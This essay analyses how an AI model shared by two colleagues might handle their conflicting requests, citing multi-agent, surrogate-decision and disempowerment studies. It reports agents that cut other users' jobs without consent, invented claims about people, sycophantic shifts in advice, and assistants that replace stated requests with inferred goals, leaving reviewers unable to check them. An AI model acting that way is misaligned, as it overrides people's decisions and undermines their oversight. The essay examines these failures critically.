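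Ana may not want Ben to know about her client, and Ben may not want Ana to know that he distrusts her code. The assistant can still use what each tells it in private. Yang and Nyarko call such an intermediary an information fiduciary, someone to whom each side can reveal sensitive information without having it used against them.

They also explain why people might speak more freely after settling. A buyer who urgently needs a domain for a product launch will hide the deadline while they are negotiating the price, since the seller could hold out for more. Once they agree on a price, the buyer can mention the deadline, and the seller can admit that they also want a quick sale. In a procurement experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite, suppliers knew which location a buyer would prefer for a project. Only 42% of them recommended it before the auction that set the price, but 94% of the winners did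 so afterwards.

This argument fits strangers selling a domain better than it fits colleagues. Ana and Ben will disagree about another release next month, and whatever Ben learns about Ana's client this week will still be useful to him then. So the assistant has to keep their reasons private even after they settle.

A proposal can reveal a reason that the assistant never mentions. If it suggests a private build that one outside client can open, Ben may guess that Ana has a client to impress. Suppose he thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of this. If the assistant always suggests private builds to people with a client demonstration and suggests them to 10% of other people, its proposal should raise his estimate to

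0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

If the assistant suggests private builds to half of the other people, his estimate should rise only to 33%. An assistant that routinely offers private builds as one of several options therefore reveals less, but it will sometimes offer them to people who have no use for them.

The assistant can also describe the plan to each user by how it affects them. Ben needs to know that no paying customer could open the build before Monday and how much work the setup would take him. He doesn't need to know who will open it. The assistant can ask both users privately whether they accept and announce the answer only if both say yes, because announcing a refusal might reveal to Ana that Ben has an objection he hasn't mentioned.

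Sometimes this isn't enough, because Ben can't judge whether to spend his weekend on a private build without knowing how much it matters to anyone. The assistant should ask Ana what it may tell him, and show her the exact wording. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), a workshop study with 12 students who had used an AI mediator on the chat service Discord, recommends giving people control over how their private reflections become public. Ana might agree to "someone needs to show this to a person outside the team on Saturday", which gives Ben what he needs without naming the client.

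The assistant should not promise more secrecy than it can provide. Yang and Nyarko point to a legal debate about whether a company can be loyal to its users when it also has a duty to its shareholders. Their AI served two strangers in a single transaction and made no money from what the strangers told it. At work, an employer may pay for the assistant and be able to read its logs, and Ana should know that before she explains why she needs the demonstration.

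### One assistant or one for each user

Ana and Ben could avoid sharing secrets with the same assistant by each using their own. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well this works when people share a scarce resource in *Worse Together*. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single AI agent acting for everyone with teams that had a separate agent for each user. Only some of the teams let their agents message each other.

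In the setting that resembles a dispute over a server, four to sixteen researchers ask to run jobs overnight on a shared budget of AI tokens that is too small for all the jobs. In one scenario, four researchers' 92 jobs would need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The users mention deadlines and consequences, and the agents have to work out which jobs matter most. In another setting, four users want to merge their code before a release. In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and the agent succeeds if it books the urgent patient in time and finds a new appointment for anyone who loses their place.

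The table gives the percentage of the best possible value for the first two settings and the success rate for the clinic. It covers only teams whose agents could send messages.

| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | Team after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | Above the single agent with 4 or 8 users |
| Token budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | Above the single agent with 4 or 8 users |
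| Code release | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Code release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 | 97 |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 71 | 95 |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 | 92 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. Each scenario included one particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent met this request about twice as often as the teams.

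The causes varied. In the token budget task, many agents never acted, and this became more common as teams grew. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run. Runs where this happened usually had higher total scores, but it would anger the users affected. In the meal and trip tasks, other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent making the booking, but that agent had often finished before it read the message.

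Communication didn't always help. In comparable runs at the clinic, Claude Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them, though agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes. When information arrived over several calls, the responsible agent already had every fact it needed in more than half of the Opus 5 failures. It often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

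The fixes differed by setting. With the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader and told it to rank jobs by value. For the code release, they told the agents the release manager's order of priority and which change to drop. At the clinic, they told agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. For meals and trips, blocking the booking until the agent had read its messages helped most. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases with this block, the agent met the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran them without changes.

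For a resource conflict, the results favour giving everyone's requests to one assistant, or at least having one agent set priorities. But with Claude Opus 5, the single agent still lost about a third of the possible value on the token budget, even though it knew everyone's requests.

Paliskara and colleagues also assigned a value to every job in the scenarios, which real users may dispute, and the simulated users' messages reflected those values accurately. If Ana and Ben knew that the assistant ranked jobs by urgency, each would have a reason to exaggerate. The paper measured success by total value, so the assistant could get a perfect score while leaving one user with nothing.

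Paliskara and colleagues tested only requests that compete for a resource but allow useful compromises. They leave terminal conflicts, in which the users' goals are incompatible, to future work. They cite Anthropic research in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a turf war. A single assistant would avoid that fight between agents, but it would still have to decide which user to disappoint.

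More than half of the Claude teams' runs in the meals and trips setting also contained invented claims about people. A shared assistant could make the same mistake while protecting a confidence. If Ben asks why it suggested a private build, it should say that it can't give the reason rather than make one up.

### When compensation makes things worse

If the assistant can't find a joint plan, it may try to compensate whoever loses. How people react to such offers can show that they aren't bargaining over means.

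Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All opposed the compromises in these deals, some of them absolutely. Forty-six percent of the settlers, for example, said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Ginges and colleagues treated such people as holding a sacred value, and the rest as having a strong preference.

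Each participant was randomly assigned one of three versions of a deal. In the first version for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third had no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

The material incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people with only a strong preference, but increased both among those with a sacred value (absolutists). A symbolic concession by the other side cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist Palestinian students by about half, and the odds of strong support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters. The concession did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so they do not seem to have valued it for any practical benefit.

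The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* reports similar reactions in other countries. In a 2010 study, Iranians who considered their country's right to a nuclear programme sacred were more violently opposed to giving it up when the deal included economic aid or lighter sanctions.

People still don't treat a sacred value as infinitely important. Ginges and colleagues note that in earlier laboratory experiments, people who were outraged at the idea of selling a sacred value could accept trading it for another one. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, as described in Scientific American, people are more willing to accept the sale of organs for transplants if they hear that it is the only way to prevent deaths, because this sets one sacred value against another. An assistant could easily abuse this finding, so it should tell users that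 a trade is necessary only when that is true.

Suppose Ben objects to the demonstration because the client sells cigarettes, and he thinks it wrong to help. A private build would not address that objection, and offering him two days' leave would probably offend him. He might object less fiercely if Ana acknowledged that his objection was legitimate and gave up something she considers a matter of principle. That may make the decision easier to live with, but they must still decide whether the client gets its demonstration. Even so, ignoring Ben's principle would be a mistake. *Reframing Sacred Values* rejects the common advice to leave sacred values until last or get round them with material incentives, and argues that understanding them can make a settlement possible.

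The assistant can't diagnose a terminal conflict just by offering compensation and watching for anger. Ginges and colleagues compared the average reactions of groups, but the assistant sees only Ben's reaction. He might be angry because the offer was too small, or because it came from Ana. He might also show no anger even though the conflict is terminal. For example, if he wants the deal to fail because he spites Ana, he may still gladly take the leave.

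A safer approach is to ask Ben whether anything would make the demonstration acceptable to him, adapting the question that Ginges and colleagues used to sort people before showing them any deal. If he names something, the assistant can start from that, and if he says that nothing would, it can stop making offers. A firm no might still be a bargaining tactic, so the assistant should believe it provisionally and check whether another plan would avoid the objection, such as letting someone else on the team handle the client.

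### Choosing a fallback

When no plan serves everyone, somebody has to lose something. De Dreu lists rules that people commonly regard as fair: equal shares, shares in proportion to what each person put in, more for whoever needs it most, more for whoever can make the best use of it, and whatever was done last time. These rules are quick to apply and seem reasonable, but each can favour one side, so people may argue about which rule to use.

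The assistant can do what the highest-ranking user wants, as the benchmark Muses-Bench requires. This is fast, and everyone knows who is responsible. It also suits organisations that have already decided who sets priorities, as with the release manager in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment. But rank is a poor guide to who has more at stake, and roommates or teammates at the same level may have no ranking. A senior user who always wins also has little reason to share information that would help the assistant find a joint plan.

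**Equal shares.** Splitting a resource equally requires no judgement about whose work matters more. Whether it wastes anything depends on how useful a partial share is. In some of the token-budget scenarios, a user's work came in ten parts, worth from 2.6 points down to 0.15, and 10 in total. If two such users count equally and the budget covers ten parts, giving everything to one user produces 10 points, while letting each complete their five most valuable parts produces 16.3. But if Ana and Ben both need the test server for the whole of Friday night, half a night is useless to both. Tossing a coin gives them equal chances and lets one of them finish.

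Taking turns lets people share something indivisible over time, though it doesn't help with a decision that happens only once. A rota works well for Ana and Ben if they need the server every week, but badly if their needs vary. Suppose the server is worth 10 points to Ana one Friday and 2 the next, while for Ben it is worth 2 and then 10. If the rota happens to match their needs, each gets 10 points a fortnight; if not, each gets 2. Letting them swap turns would fix this. So would giving each of them a limited number of priority claims, which also discourages them from exaggerating, because someone who uses a claim on a trivial job won't have it for an urgent one.

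**Voting.** A vote gives everyone an equal say, and the losers can see why they lost. With only two users, it will usually end in a tie. In a larger team, it ignores how much people care. If four people would each gain 1 point from a Monday release and Ana would lose 10, Monday wins four votes to one. Someone with unusual needs could lose every time.

The assistant can explain the conflict and ask the users to settle it. This keeps them in control, and they may know something that it doesn't. It seems the best choice for a conflict over principle, where a coin toss or a points system may itself cause offence. But it takes time, and delay can favour one user. If Ana wants to release on Friday and Ben wants to wait, Ben gets his way if neither replies by Friday night. The assistant should therefore set a deadline and say what it will do if nobody answers. Choosing the option that is easiest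 to reverse is sensible for one decision, since the team can release later but can't undo a crash in front of customers, but as a standing rule it would favour the more cautious user every time.

Users can agree on one of these rules before a conflict arises, when nobody knows whom it will favour. The assistant can then treat the rule's result as Yang and Nyarko treated the first agreement, and replace it only with a plan that every user prefers. If the rota gives Ben the server on Friday, Ana can ask for a better arrangement without risking her next turn, and Ben can refuse any arrangement he doesn't like.

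A guaranteed fallback might also make people less forthcoming. Yang and Nyarko cite earlier studies in which negotiators with a better alternative shared no more information, and sometimes less. Ben, who already has the server, may see no reason to answer the assistant's questions. The assistant could first tell him what he might gain, such as Ana's help with his repair on Saturday, and then ask whether he could do without the server for part of the night.

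## What goes wrong when an assistant second-guesses stated aims

If Ben won't answer the assistant's questions, it could try to guess his answers. An assistant second-guesses a user when it acts on a goal it has inferred instead of the aim the user stated. For example, when Ana asks for a Friday release, the assistant might decide that she only needs a demonstration, create the private build and tell her afterwards. She never agreed to that plan, and it suits her only if the assistant guessed correctly.

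### Wrong guesses

Hospitals have long relied on guesses like this. When a patient is too ill to decide on treatment, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative or someone the patient has named, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by giving them and the patients the same hypothetical cases and comparing their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices with 68% accuracy. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate, nor were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

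A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), gives a median surrogate accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. Its findings on discussion are more encouraging. Surrogates were more accurate in one study if they had talked about the patient's preferences, and in another if they had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher.

Even these figures can make surrogates look better than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so saying yes for everyone would have been more accurate. Patients were more divided about joining a certain kind of clinical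 trial, and there surrogates matched them about 49% of the time, no better than chance. Likewise, an assistant that guesses most requests correctly may have learned only that most people want ordinary things.

Surrogates make errors partly because they mix their own wishes with the patient's. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It suggests that some wrong predictions come from differences in how much risk each partner will accept.

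AI has so far predicted patients' preferences about as well as relatives do, or slightly better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the participants' own partners, with a top accuracy of 70.6%. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models predict the choices of average patients with a similar accuracy, about 70%, but that it is unclear whether they can predict how individuals differ.

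Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to a more personal version of these tools, a language model trained on a patient's emails, posts and other digital traces. If the traces show what the patient wanted, people can read them directly and see the context. If they don't, the model will produce something plausible that at best reflects what similar people want. The objection is stronger for a shared assistant, because Ana is awake and can answer questions.

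People's everyday preferences are hard to predict too. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, helped 12 people in the UK build AI agents to represent them on home energy. Each participant corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own, and revised the description if the answers differed too much. The participants and their agents then answered new questions separately. Some agents matched their participant on the direction of every answer, while at least one differed on nearly all of them. Participants sometimes took neither side of a question, but the agents never did, and the agents' answers were more alike than the participants' were. The agents were most accurate on questions that nearly all the participants answered the same way, where knowing the individual mattered least.

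A joint plan for two users depends on the assistant's guesses about both, so errors compound. If the assistant is right about each person 68% of the time, and its errors about them are independent, it will be right about both only 46% of the time.

### Right guesses that users didn't authorise

Even a correct guess about what a user wants may not entitle the assistant to act on it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits the surrogate's task into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that this is what ought to happen). A good prediction answers only the factual question. The moral claim arises because the patient can no longer decide. When adults can decide, doctors should follow the wishes they express.

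The argument from autonomy is that people have a claim to make their own decisions as well as a claim to good results. If a friend cancels your holiday and books one that you enjoy more, she has still taken a decision away from you. On this view, Ana is entitled to choose a public release for her demonstration, even if a private build would work equally well. There are also practical reasons to respect her choice. She may know something about the client that she hasn't mentioned, and she can't make plans around an assistant that might do something else. These practical reasons would weaken if the assistant got better at guessing what she wants, but she would still have a claim to make the decision herself.

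This claim gives Ana a reason to object if the assistant replaces her request without telling her, but it doesn't entitle her to a Friday release, because the release also affects Ben. Even if she loses the argument with Ben, she can still decide whether a private build is an acceptable substitute.

Defenders of second-guessing can reply that nobody can help a person without reading their intent. Ana didn't say what time on Friday she wanted the release, and an assistant that published it at one minute to midnight would follow her words but ignore their obvious purpose. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea of acting on intent to "Do What I Mean" software from around 1970, which corrected programmers' errors by interpreting what they had meant to write. It adds that a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by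 accident.

Both sides can accept that the assistant has to fill in what a request leaves open, but they disagree about whether it may also change what the request specifies. Choosing ten o'clock on Friday morning fills a gap, but replacing the public release with a private build changes something Ana specified. The distinction is less clear when a request contains an obvious slip, such as a date with last year's year, because following it literally would help nobody.

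Most people seem comfortable informing others but much less comfortable choosing for them. NHH's *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic Preferences* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could intervene before someone else made a risky choice. Over 85% were willing to provide information, but only about a third would remove the risky option. The participants were judging other people's choices, though, and someone facing a hard decision may be glad to let another person make it.

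An assistant that wants to serve a person's deeper aims also has to decide which version of the person to serve. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisers that model both who a user is now and who the user hopes to become. If a user asked whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host, such an adviser would look for the answer most likely to bring the user closer to becoming that person. But people's hopes can be vague or contradictory, and they change. If Ben wants free weekends but keeps approving Friday releases, the assistant can't tell from this whether he is failing to live up to his aim or has stopped caring about it. Lang wants the adviser to raise such discrepancies and reason about them with the user, with more authority than a flatterer but less than someone who decides for the user.

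### Reinterpreting one user's request for the other's benefit

An assistant that misreads its only user's request mainly harms that user, but when Ana and Ben share an assistant, its reading of Ben's request also determines what Ana gets. Suppose the assistant decides that Ben is "really" worried about lasting damage from a crash, so it releases the software on Friday with a switch that returns customers to the old version if anything breaks. By its own account, it has met both goals. Ana gets exactly what she asked for, but Ben wanted no paying customer to encounter untested code, and now all of them will.

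The assistant could just as easily have reinterpreted Ana's request. If she "really" wants the client to see what the product does, a recorded video will do, and the team can release on Monday. In fact her client needs to try the software. With some illustrative payoffs, the three possibilities are:

| What the assistant believes | Plan | Ana's real payoff | Ben's real payoff | Score the assistant calculates | Real score |
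|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben only fears lasting damage | Friday release with a switch | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ana only needs to show the product | Monday release and a video | 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Both users' reasons, as they gave them | Private build | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The score can't show the mistake, because the assistant calculates it from payoffs it has guessed. The assistant could fairly suggest the switch, and Ben might accept it, but here the assistant has made the decision for him.

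An assistant can make this error without favouring anyone, by searching hard for a reading that removes the conflict. Suppose it considers ten possible reasons for Ben's request, and each false reason independently has a 10% chance of seeming both plausible and compatible with a Friday release. The probability that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the assistant will often find a harmless motive for Ben whether or not he has one.

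An assistant that second-guesses stated aims may also favour whoever is talking to it. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested AI models that advised either a patient or a caregiver about the patient's care. In some conversations, the speaker expressed a preference for an inferior option. By the fifth turn, the models had switched their advice in 45.3% of cases when the patient expressed the preference and 44.7% when the caregiver did, compared with about 15% when the speaker was neutral. The caregiver's preference therefore influenced the models about as much as the patient's, even though the care was for the patient. If a shared assistant behaves the same way, Ana can persuade it to accept an account of Ben's motives that suits her while he is away.

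Standard tests may not reveal the problem. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks for AI agents treat the person an agent works for and the person it is talking to as a single user. The paper focuses on agents that should stay loyal to the one side they represent, for instance in a phone dispute over a bill. Training an assistant to defend whoever gave it the task would help in those cases but make matters worse for Ana and Ben, who are both entitled to the same assistant's help.

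In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 people experienced in making medical decisions for others supported using software to predict what patients would want, but one of their main concerns was that it might be used to deny expensive care. A hospital could say it was respecting the patient's wishes while saving its own money. An employer who pays for an AI assistant could benefit in the same way if the assistant keeps concluding that employees don't really want the costlier option.

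The clearest sign of partiality in a single case is a plan that matches one user's stated aim exactly but depends on reinterpreting the other's. Another check is to swap the users' names and roles, leave their reasons unchanged, and see whether the assistant still reinterprets the same request. Over a longer period, the team can also count whose requests are reinterpreted. If the assistant reinterpreted only one person's request in each of 20 conflicts, and 15 of those requests were Ben's, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. This would justify reviewing the cases but wouldn't prove bias, because Ben may explain himself less than Ana does.

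### Changing what people want

When an assistant tells people what they want, it can make a wrong guess accurate by persuading them. Fell's participants sometimes preferred the agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds. One man had opposed automatic control of his appliances. After reading the agent's answer, he decided he objected only to control by a third party and would like to manage his own usage with smart controls. His revised view may well be a better description of what he had wanted all along.

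Another case is harder to defend. A participant discussing a cheaper energy tariff for households in difficulty liked the idea of making it depend on the time of use, because this might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it could be for such households to change when they use power. The participant then said that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The answer contradicted the participant's stated opinion, but it was also kinder, and the participant may have approved of it because people like to see themselves as kind.

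Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but they had not seen how its answers to the new questions compared with their own. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" because taking part gave people confidence that the later comparison did not support. They had corrected the agent themselves, watched it improve, and may have felt some pride in it. People also tend to find general statements personal when told that the statements describe them. Fell adds that people had few settled views on these unfamiliar topics, so there was no fixed set of true preferences to measure the agents against.

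A person's approval of an assistant's guess about their reasons is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the assistant guesses Ben's reason correctly 68% of the time. If Ben agrees with every correct guess and half of the wrong ones, he will approve 84% of the guesses, and about a fifth of those (16 out of 84) will be wrong. If he acts on the wrong guesses he approved, they may become his actual reasons.

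People who think carefully about a subject for the first time often should revise their views. But an assistant can have difficulty telling reflection from influence, because both can end with the person saying "yes, that's what I meant".

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to rate the conversations so that nobody on the team had to read users' messages. The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgments or actions don't fit their own values. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who regularly asked Claude what was right or wrong would show moderate potential for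 distorted value judgments.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. An assistant that a couple shares at home therefore seems to carry more of this risk than one that helps Ana and Ben publish software.

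The 8% figure depends on where the model separates mild from moderate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). If a person would rate a conversation mild and the model rates it moderate, the two count as agreeing, but the conversation is still included in the 8%.

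Sharma and colleagues found direct signs of harm less often. In 0.018% of conversations, they found evidence that users had acted against their values. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but they warn that their method would miss many cases of harm. Someone who has fully adopted the assistant's account of what matters to them would have no regret to express, so the transcript would not show that they had been influenced.

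The study also found that when conversations risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. For instance, Claude might declare that an absent person was clearly a narcissist. If Ana got a similar verdict on Ben's caution, it would affect both her view of him and the assistant's search for a plan. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline. Training an assistant on users' approval could therefore strengthen the behaviour.

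Sharma and colleagues accept that people sensibly defer to doctors and other experts. They consider deference harmful when it leaves people with false beliefs or choices that don't fit their values. In *Intent-Aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation*, Mitelut and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that, because intent can be manipulated, a safe system must protect people's ability to make future choices as well as follow their intent.

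### Losing the means to check

Anyone can check whether the assistant followed Ana's request by seeing if the new version came out on Friday. But if the assistant acts on what it thinks she wanted, a reviewer also has to know whether it was right about her, and the only record may be the assistant's own conclusion. Ben faces the same problem if he complains about a Friday release, because the assistant can answer that it served his real goal. If it also claims to know that goal better than he does, nothing he says can prove it wrong.

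Researchers who predict patients' wishes face an extreme version of this problem. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) estimates that preferences change unpredictably in about 30% of patients. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) explains that once patients can no longer decide, there is no true answer to compare a prediction with, because serious illness often changes what people want. Interviewing survivors doesn't solve this, since they know how the treatment turned out. Nearly all the studies it reviewed cautioned that a prediction should inform the doctor's or surrogate's decision and never replace it.

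Ana and Ben can still say what they want, but it matters when the assistant asks. If it asks Ana about the private build on Friday, it learns whether she accepts the plan. If it waits until Monday, her answer will also depend on how well the demonstration went. A good result would make the assistant's guess look right even if she would have refused beforehand.

Users may not realise there is something to check. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) is about assistants that act for people without their awareness, and whether people recognise when an assistant has overstepped. If Ana's demonstration works, she may assume that the public release went ahead. She could then tell other customers that they have access to a version they can't actually open.

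Some errors are invisible to any one person. Fell asked whether electric car chargers should slow down when there is little renewable power. Whenever a participant and an agent disagreed, the participant opposed the slowdown and the agent supported it. Each participant could have noticed at most one disagreement, and only someone who compared all the agents could have seen that they leaned the same way. In a company with hundreds of users, a small lean towards caution or speed could change many decisions without giving anyone an obvious reason to complain.

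*From Weights to Words* (2026) tests a way to make guesses visible. A model infers a person's preferences from their choices and lists its three strongest inferences in plain language, and the person affirms or removes each one. If a shared assistant logged these answers next to the original requests, a reviewer could separate what Ben asked for from what the assistant inferred and what he later approved. The log would not show whether he approved a guess because it was true or because it sounded good.

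### The cost of taking requests literally

An assistant that avoids these failures by doing exactly what people say runs into other problems. With Ana and Ben, it would give one of them 10 and the other 0, although a plan worth 9 to each was available. It would also act on every mistake that users make about their own interests.

Milli and colleagues studied this trade-off with a mathematical model. A person knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot wants the same thing but can learn what it is only from the orders. The probability that the person orders an action *a* is proportional to

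exp(Q(a) / β)

where Q(a) is how good the action is for them and β determines how often they make mistakes. If there are two actions, one is better by 2 points, and β is 2, the person orders the better one 73% of the time. With β close to 0 they almost never get it wrong, and with a very large β they choose at random.

The robot's autonomy advantage is how much better its actions are for the person, on average, than the orders would have been:

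Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(order)]

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the person can expect to do at least as well as one that always obeys, because it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. If the person never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by departing from orders, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants, because each order reveals less.

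The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose Ben can test for zero, four or eight hours, and the assistant assumes that his payoff rises or falls steadily with the amount of testing. Under that assumption, the best choice is always eight hours or none. Ben asks for four because he has to collect his daughter from school, but the assistant will never follow that order, however often he repeats it.

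In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the person cared about ten features of each action. Robots that considered only some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Robots that considered all ten plus some irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that followed every order. It is therefore safer for a robot to consider too many features than too few.

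Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order, it infers the preferences that best explain that order alone, then checks whether they would have led it to the same action. They nearly always should, since some set of preferences will usually explain a single order. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot that ran this check on the first ten orders did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

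A simpler calculation shows how accurate a guess has to be. Suppose Ana has two options, her own request serves her best 80% of the time, and the assistant's guess is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, her request is right in 63% of cases. If the assistant's accuracy rose to 90%, her request would be right in only 31% of them. The 68% to 71% accuracy in the medical studies would therefore justify departing from requests only when people are wrong about their own interests about 30% of the time or more, even before counting their claim to decide for themselves.

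Milli and colleagues' robot served one simulated person and could not ask questions. Their proof does not cover what to do when two people's orders conflict. Fell's more recent experiment involved real people and shows how easily agents can miss a person's concern. The interviews had not covered electric cars, so when asked about slower charging, the agents talked about the benefits to the power grid, while the people who objected were thinking about needing the car urgently. The agents gave no sign that they lacked information. They tended to fall back on the person's "core values", and they gave strong answers more often than the people did.

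Fell's results also suggest that the advice to add more features is less safe for language models. One participant opposed the special energy tariff, so the agent's description came to include a preference for other kinds of support. When a new proposal involved such a tariff, the agent opposed it and cited that preference, but the participant was neutral. The added preference had fixed an earlier answer but made this one worse. Telling the assistant that Ben once delayed a release over untested code could have the same effect if it then assumes that the code is always what worries him.

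## When to follow a request, ask about it or propose another way

Ana has asked for a Friday release, and the assistant suspects that a private build would suit her better. Leaving Ben aside for now, it can release on Friday as she asked, make the private build instead, or check with her first. The best choice depends on four numbers:

- p, the chance that the assistant's guess about her goal is right
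- g, how much she gains from the private build if the guess is right
- L, how much she loses from it if the guess is wrong
- c, what it costs her to answer a question.

The table shows the value of each choice relative to following the request, which counts as 0. In the example, L is much larger than g because a private build would save Ana a little trouble if the guess is right, but could make her lose the client if she had promised a public launch.

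| Choice | Value | With p = 0.8, g = 5, L = 30, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the request | 0 | 0 |
| Act on the guess | pg − (1 − p)L | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Ask first | pg − c | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The last row assumes that Ana answers accurately and that the assistant releases on Friday if its guess was wrong. Asking is better than following the request when pg is greater than c, and better than acting on the guess when (1 − p)L is greater than c. With these values of g, L and c, asking is best for any p between 20% and about 97%, so a rough estimate of p is enough.

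Unreliable answers do more damage. If Ana agrees with every right guess and half of the wrong ones, asking is worth 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, no better than doing what she said. A more neutral question that cut the share of wrong guesses she accepts to a tenth would raise the value of asking to 2.4. Improving the guess to 90% accuracy without changing the question would raise it only to 2.

The assistant also has to choose between proposing a plan ("Would a private build do?") and asking an open question ("What do you need the release for?"). A proposal is quicker to answer but tests only one guess. Suppose Ana's request has four equally likely reasons, and each calls for a different plan that would gain her 5. Proposing one of the plans is worth 0.25 × 5 − 1 = 0.25, where the 1 is the burden of answering. An open question would identify the right plan, so it would be worth 5 − 2 = 3 even if the burden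 of explaining her reason and then approving the plan were 2. A proposal is worth that much only if the assistant is at least 80% sure of her reason.

### When the assistant can skip the question

Suppose Ana asks for a list of every bug the team has fixed since the last release. The assistant guesses that she wants to show it to her client, who would care about only a few of them, so it puts those few above the full list. If the guess is wrong, she has to scroll down. With L at 2 instead of 30 and the other numbers unchanged, acting on the guess is worth 3.6 and asking is still worth 3, because a question would inconvenience her more than the occasional mistake.

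Asking can also be pointless when the gain is small. If the private build would gain Ana only 1, asking would be worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the assistant should release on Friday.

A mistaken but reversible action does little harm only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose Ana loses 2 from a wrong guess if she notices it and 30 if she doesn't. If she notices 90% of the time, L averages 4.8 and acting is worth 3.04, about the same as asking. If she notices 80% of the time, acting is worth 2.48 and the assistant should ask. The assistant can make reversible actions safer by telling her what it changed.

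The calculation leaves out Ana's claim to make her own decisions. The assistant should therefore act on a guess without asking her only if the result keeps everything she specified, as the rearranged list does.

### Why each user has to agree

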